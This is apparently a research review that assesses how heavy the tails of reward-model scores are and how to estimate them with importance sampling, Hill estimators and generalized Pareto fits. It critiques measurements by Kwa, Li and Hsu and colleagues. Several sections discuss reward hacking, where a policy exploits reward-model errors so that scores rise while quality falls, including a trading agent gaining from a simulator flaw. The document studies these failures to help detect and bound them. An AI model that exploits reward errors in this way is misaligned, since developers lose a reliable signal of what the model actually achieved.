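In their main test, Jones and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a normal distribution fitted to all the values of ψ. They call these forecasts high-quality, which seems generous for single probabilities, though 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. For p, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same content.

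Using the reward score in place of ψ would assume an exponential tail, which is the boundary between light and heavy tails that the developer wants to test. The method is better suited to defining the behavior as scoring above a dangerous level, estimating its probability for a few hundred prompts, and extrapolating to the worst prompt in a training set of 100,000. The extrapolation would still assume a straight line, but that assumption would be about how prompts differ rather than about the reward tail.

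### Applying these methods to reward scores

RLHF produces a policy that can serve as the proposal distribution. Wu and Hilton weight each input by its original probability times e^(s/T), where s is the logit of the target token and T sets how strongly the weighting favors high logits. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective has the same form, with the reward in place of s and β in place of T. A policy trained against the reward model therefore concentrates on high-scoring responses, while the penalty keeps it close to the base policy.

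Suppose base scores are normal with standard deviation σ, and a developer trains an optimal policy with β = σ/6. Its average score is 6σ above the base average, and its divergence from the base policy is 18 nats. The probability that a base policy response scores more than 6σ above the base average is about 1 in a billion. The developer could estimate this probability from 1,000 of the trained policy's responses with a relative standard error of roughly 8%. Plain sampling would need about 150 billion responses for the same precision.

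Real policies won't reduce the number of responses needed by nearly this much. At the exact optimum, a response's weight depends only on its score, but imperfect training adds noise to the weight. If this noise gives the log weight a standard deviation of 3 at every score, the number of responses needed rises by a factor of about e^9, or 8,100. In a 500-token response, independent errors of 0.13 nats per token are enough to produce that standard deviation.

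The developer also needs the log-probability of every sampled response under both policies, which rules out models available only through an interface that hides these values. If sampling from the proposal discards unlikely tokens, the estimate leaves out every response that the proposal can no longer produce, however probable it is under the base policy. Training may find only one exploit, so it makes sense to combine proposals from several runs with examples found by search. The developer can compare the weighted estimate with plain sampling at a score that about 1 in 1,000 base responses exceed, although agreement there doesn't guarantee accuracy at higher scores.

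A brief search found no work that uses importance sampling or splitting to estimate the upper tail of a reward model's scores, though it may have missed some. The closest published attempt may be *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a general framework for estimating rare events and their errors. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments sample from a distribution tilted by a judge's score and measure the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories. A reward model's score could replace readability.

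## What has been measured on open reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward scores to find out whether catastrophic Goodhart could arise with the open reward models of the time. In February 2026, Li and colleagues measured them so they could use a small sample to predict the best score among many responses. A month later, Hsu and colleagues measured them to decide, prompt by prompt, how far to trust the highest scores. All three groups used plain sampling, but their results can't be compared directly because they scored different kinds of text and estimated different quantities.

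### Random tokens and generated text

Kwa and colleagues chose two reward models that did reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. One was an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. (One sentence in the paper names Llama 7B-chat, which is not a reward model, as the second scorer, but the results and plots are for Starling.)

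The Pythia model's scores followed a nearly straight line on a normal probability plot. The only other result for this model is a histogram, so there is no Hill estimate to compare with Starling's. The near-normal shape is also weak evidence about ordinary text. Long sequences of random tokens are statistically alike, and if a score sums many small effects from individual tokens, it tends towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem, regardless of how the reward model scores real responses.

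Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. The histogram had a slight right skew, and the normal probability plot showed a heavier tail than a normal distribution's. The exponential plot of the upper half was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues report that the Hill estimate was 0.20 "for higher values", presumably of k, and fluctuated for lower ones.

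Taken at face value, a shape of 0.20 means a power law with exponent 5, which would have finite variance but still be heavy-tailed enough for the theorem on unlimited proxy reward. But the Hill estimator can't return zero, and it also gives 0.20 on light-tailed distributions. It does so on about the top 4% of a standard normal distribution and about the top 1.6% of an exponential distribution that starts at zero. A steady estimate at large k adds little evidence, because the estimator's bias is largest there. The estimate also depends on the zero point of Starling's scores, and Kwa and colleagues don't mention shifting them.

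The highest score can be used as a rough check on how heavy the tail is. Suppose the estimate of 0.20 came from the top 4% of the sample, which is 1,200 scores. The highest score would typically be about 4.4 times the threshold (the score at the 4% cutoff) under a power law with exponent 5, and about 2.3 times the threshold under a standard normal distribution. The Hill plot would have been much easier to interpret if the paper had reported the highest score, the threshold and k, the number of top scores used. Kwa and colleagues correctly conclude that the plot is consistent with a light tail, but it is also consistent with a heavy one.

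In the third sample, Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens, and Starling scored them. The histogram was skewed to the left, although the same reward model's scores for random tokens were skewed to the right. The scores were close to normal on the normal probability plot. The Hill plot never settled, so it gives no evidence for either a heavy or a light tail. The exponential plot is more informative because it bent downwards, which happens when a tail falls faster than an exponential.

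Kwa and colleagues judged that bend by eye and did not fit a GPD or report a test, although the sample was large enough for one. At a 95% threshold, 16,000 scores leave 800 exceedances. The coefficient of variation of those exceedances would be about 0.89 for a normal tail and 1 for an exponential tail. The standard error in the exponential case would be about 0.035, so a test would probably have distinguished the two.

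The five random tokens at the start of every sequence are a bigger limitation. A chat model may well respond to such an opening by asking what the user meant, and scores for such replies are weak evidence about answers to real questions. Each opening also led to only one response, so the sample mixes thousands of openings and can't be used to estimate the tail for any one of them. The limit of 133 tokens excludes any error that appears only in long responses.

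### Completions of mathematics answers

The samples from Li and colleagues come closer to the tail for a single prompt. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, begin an answer to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. They then generated 5,000 completions of this partial answer and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model. They did this for two partial answers. In their main experiments, a partial answer is the first 100 tokens.

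They fitted a normal curve to the top 20% of each sample, or 1,000 scores. To measure the fit, they plotted the observed scores against the predicted ones and calculated R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.9957 and 0.9989 for the two upper tails, compared with 0.9851 and 0.9707 for normal curves fitted to all 5,000 scores, so the upper tails were closer to normal than the distributions as a whole.

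R² is usually high when both sets of values are sorted in ascending order, so it helps to compare it with the R² for other tails. The table shows the R² that a normal tail would give in the same comparison with an unlimited sample, calculated as the squared correlation.

| True distribution of the top 20% | Tail | R² against a normal tail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 1 |
| Exponential | light | 0.976 |
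| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 0.2 | heavy | 0.994 |
| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 1 | heavy | 0.82 |

The observed values clearly rule out the wider lognormal and are evidence against an exponential tail. They don't rule out the narrower lognormal, because 0.9957 is barely above 0.994 and sampling noise could easily explain the difference. A high R² is therefore weak evidence about the tail beyond the sample.

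Li and colleagues also drew histograms for nine more partial answers to randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems and found by eye that a normal curve matched the top 20% of each. They describe these histograms as "strictly validating" their assumption of a normal tail, which is too strong a claim for a visual check. All eleven examples also come from one small language model, one exam and one reward model.

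Even if the scores for completions of each partial answer had a normal tail, the scores for the whole prompt might not have a light tail, because they combine completions of many different partial answers.

### Predicting the best of many responses

A tail estimate makes predictions about scores that the sample doesn't contain, and Li and colleagues have a method that could test theirs. It takes the top 10% of a small sample and calculates their mean and variance. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, these should be

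mean = μ + σλ,

variance = σ²(1 + zλ − λ²),

where z = 1.28 is the standard normal threshold for the top 10%, and λ = 1.755 is the average of a standard normal variable above that threshold. Solving the two equations gives μ and σ. The predicted average score of the best of n responses is then μ + σE(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 1,000, E(n) is 3.24.

The prediction depends strongly on the shape of the tail. Suppose two distributions have the same threshold for the top 10% and the same mean excess above it, but one has a normal tail and the other an exponential one. In units of the normal distribution's standard deviation, the best of 500 responses would score 3.04 on average with the normal tail and 3.41 with the exponential tail. For the best of 5,000, the averages would be 3.68 and 4.50.

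Li and colleagues don't report how close their predicted best scores came to the actual ones, but their existing samples would allow a rough check. A normal distribution could be fitted to half of the 5,000 scores for a partial answer. The other half could be split into five groups of 500, and the best score in each group compared with the prediction. Repeating this for a few dozen partial answers would test the normal tail on scores not used in the fit.

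They do show that the predictions are useful for search. With a budget of 1,000 responses, their algorithm writes 8 partial answers, completes each one 65 times, and spends the remaining budget on the one with the highest predicted maximum. On AIME 2024, the best scores found for the 30 problems added up to 120.2 with this method and 92.9 with ordinary best-of-n, both using the 1-billion-parameter model.

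This is weak evidence for a normal tail, because the algorithm only has to rank the partial answers correctly. Li and colleagues describe fitting the tail to the top 10% of 65 scores, which is six or seven scores. That is enough to detect that one partial answer has a higher average or a larger spread than another, but not to distinguish a normal tail from an exponential one. In another comparison with a budget of 500, choosing by predicted maximum gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 for choosing by average score. The difference suggests that spread matters, but a method that assumed an exponential tail would also favor partial answers with a large spread.

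Some of the published totals also conflict. For best-of-n with 1,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, Li and colleagues give 247.1 in one place and 337.9 in another. For the smaller model, the best-of-n total is 119.8 with 700 responses but 92.9 with 1,000, although a larger budget can't lower the expected best score. The direction of the result may still be right, but we can't judge from these totals how accurate the predictions were.

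### Estimates for 500 separate prompts

Hsu and colleagues estimated a tail for each prompt so that they could adjust how strongly they selected for high scores. They first rescaled the scores r to lie between 0 and 1, then assumed that the gap to the maximum, 1 − r, is smaller than u with probability

P(1 − r < u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

They estimated κ by applying the Hill formula to 1/(1 − r), which follows a power law with shape κ under this assumption. The scores have a maximum, so their extreme-value shape is negative (ξ = −κ). The table shows what different values of κ mean if the formula holds over the whole range of scores.

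| κ | ξ of the scores | Responses above 0.5 | Responses above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | −3 | 79% | 46% |

Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when κ is large. A large κ means a strongly negative ξ, where the distribution stops abruptly at its upper limit, so their "heavy" tails don't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues report.

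The published estimates come from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback. A fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B model wrote 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.2 scored them. Hsu and colleagues then applied the Hill formula to the top 32 scores for each prompt. They show the estimates only in a plot, where the tails range from light to heavy by their definition. They used a reference value of 0.1 for κ in this experiment and say elsewhere that they set it to the median estimate, so the median was probably about 0.1, which would correspond to ξ of about −0.1.

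The estimated tail shape of −0.1 depends on the assumed maximum score, so it doesn't show that the reward model's tail really has that shape. For normally distributed scores, which have ξ = 0, the top 32 of 1,024 give κ of about 0.10 if the assumed maximum is six standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.05 if it is ten. Hsu and colleagues report dividing scores by a maximum but don't give its value.

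The same dependence could explain some of the variation between prompts. Suppose the scores for two prompts are normal with the same standard deviation, but one average is two standard deviations higher. If the assumed maximum is six standard deviations above the lower average, it is four above the higher one. The κ estimates are then about 0.10 and 0.23, even though the tails have the same shape. Preference training often leaves such offsets between prompts arbitrary, so variation in the κ estimates doesn't by itself show that the tails differ.

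These data could support a much better measurement. The prompts were real instructions, and responses were generally sampled at temperature 1, without discarding unlikely tokens, up to a limit of 512 tokens. For AlpacaFarm, Hsu and colleagues generated 12,600 responses to each of 805 prompts, about 10 million in total. The top 1% for a single prompt contains 126 scores, enough to estimate a ξ near zero with a standard error of about 0.09. Fitting a GPD to the raw scores would avoid the need to assume a maximum.

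### The measurements side by side

The second-to-last column of the table gives the 95% upper limit on the probability of a class of responses that does not appear in the sample.

| Source and reward model | Text scored | Scores | Tool | Result | Limit on an unseen class | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | 30,000 | Normal plot | Near normal | 1 in 10,000 | Gibberish |
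| Kwa and colleagues, Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | 30,000 | Normal, exponential and Hill plots | Heavier than normal, Hill about 0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | Gibberish, with one outlier |
| Kwa and colleagues, Starling 7B-alpha | Llama 7B-chat text | 16,000 | Normal, exponential and Hill plots | Near normal, no Hill plateau | 1 in 5,300 | Random openings, short text |
| Li and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Completions of two partial answers | 5,000 each | Normal fit to top 20% | R² of 0.996 and 0.999 | 1 in 1,700 | One exam, no check of predictions |
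| Hsu and colleagues, Llama-based 3B | Answers to 500 prompts | 1,024 each | Hill formula on the gap to a maximum | κ varies, median probably near 0.1 | 1 in 340 | Depends on the assumed maximum |

The table contains no clear example of a heavy tail. The one ambiguous result comes from random tokens, which a base policy almost never generates. The results for generated text suggest light tails, and the normal fits to the Skywork scores are the best evidence for a single prompt.

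The more realistic samples are also smaller. Choosing the best of 30,000 responses moves a policy by up to 9.3 nats, compared with up to 7.5 for the best of 5,000 and 5.9 for the best of 1,024. Hsu and colleagues' plot uses more than 500,000 scores in total, but the relevant limit for RLHF is the one for each prompt.

The plots in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and Zhang and colleagues' attack on a Skywork model show that tails are not always near-normal, but neither establishes a heavy tail under a base policy.

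### Reward hacking without heavy tails

If open reward models do have light tails, something else must explain why optimizing them can reduce quality, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found. The theorem for light-tailed errors predicts that utility should keep rising, but it assumes that error and utility are independent. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails. Responses with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

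They also suggest that the OpenAI reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors that open models lack. Sampled scores from open models can't be used to test that possibility.

Experiments by Hsu and colleagues suggest that dependence alone could explain why strong selection reduces quality. The researchers compared selection methods on three sets of questions with checkable answers, using three language models and four reward models. As the number of responses rose to 1,024, accuracy under best-of-n often began to fall while the reward model's score kept improving. Quality also fell as the score improved on AlpacaFarm, where a separate reward model judged quality. These declines all occurred within 5.9 nats of the base policy and with scores that Hsu and colleagues treat as bounded. A developer who measures a light tail should therefore still expect strong selection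 to reduce quality.

### Rewards from code and real-world outcomes

Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards could have heavier tails than the ones they measured, mainly because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications. Their example is a stock-trading agent. Clipping its reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no reason to care about the largest gains and losses. They are less worried about clipping when the reward was never exactly what the developer wanted, as in Atari games, where researchers often clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1.

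How heavy the tail can be depends largely on how the developer defines the reward. If code earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, the reward can't have a heavy tail. If the reward is the factor by which the new code runs faster, a program that just returns a stored answer might score 1,000 or more. Process reward models score each step of a solution. Averaging step scores between 0 and 1 gives a bounded reward, while adding them gives a reward whose tail depends on how many steps the model writes.

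But a reward can be heavy-tailed even if its error is not. If the trading agent's profit is measured correctly and profit is what the developer wants, there is no error. The danger comes from measurement mistakes, such as a flaw in a market simulator that occasionally reports an enormous profit. Such mistakes could easily have a heavy tail, but real trading profits have one too, so a very high reward could come from either.

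Kwa and colleagues consider an optimizer that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold t. If error and utility are independent and both have power-law tails, their theorem predicts that selection eventually gains nothing when the error's tail is so much heavier that the utility's exponent exceeds the error's by more than 1. With an error exponent of 2, for example, the utility's exponent must be above 3.

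If the utility's exponent is 2.5 instead, the error still has the heavier tail, and most of the highest scores are mistakes. The share that reflects real success shrinks roughly like 1/√t as the threshold t rises. But each real success is worth at least about t, so the average utility of the selected responses grows like √t. For rewards based on real-world outcomes, a developer would need to estimate the tails of both the error and the true outcome, because a heavy tail in the reward alone wouldn't show whether the highest-scoring results were worth having.
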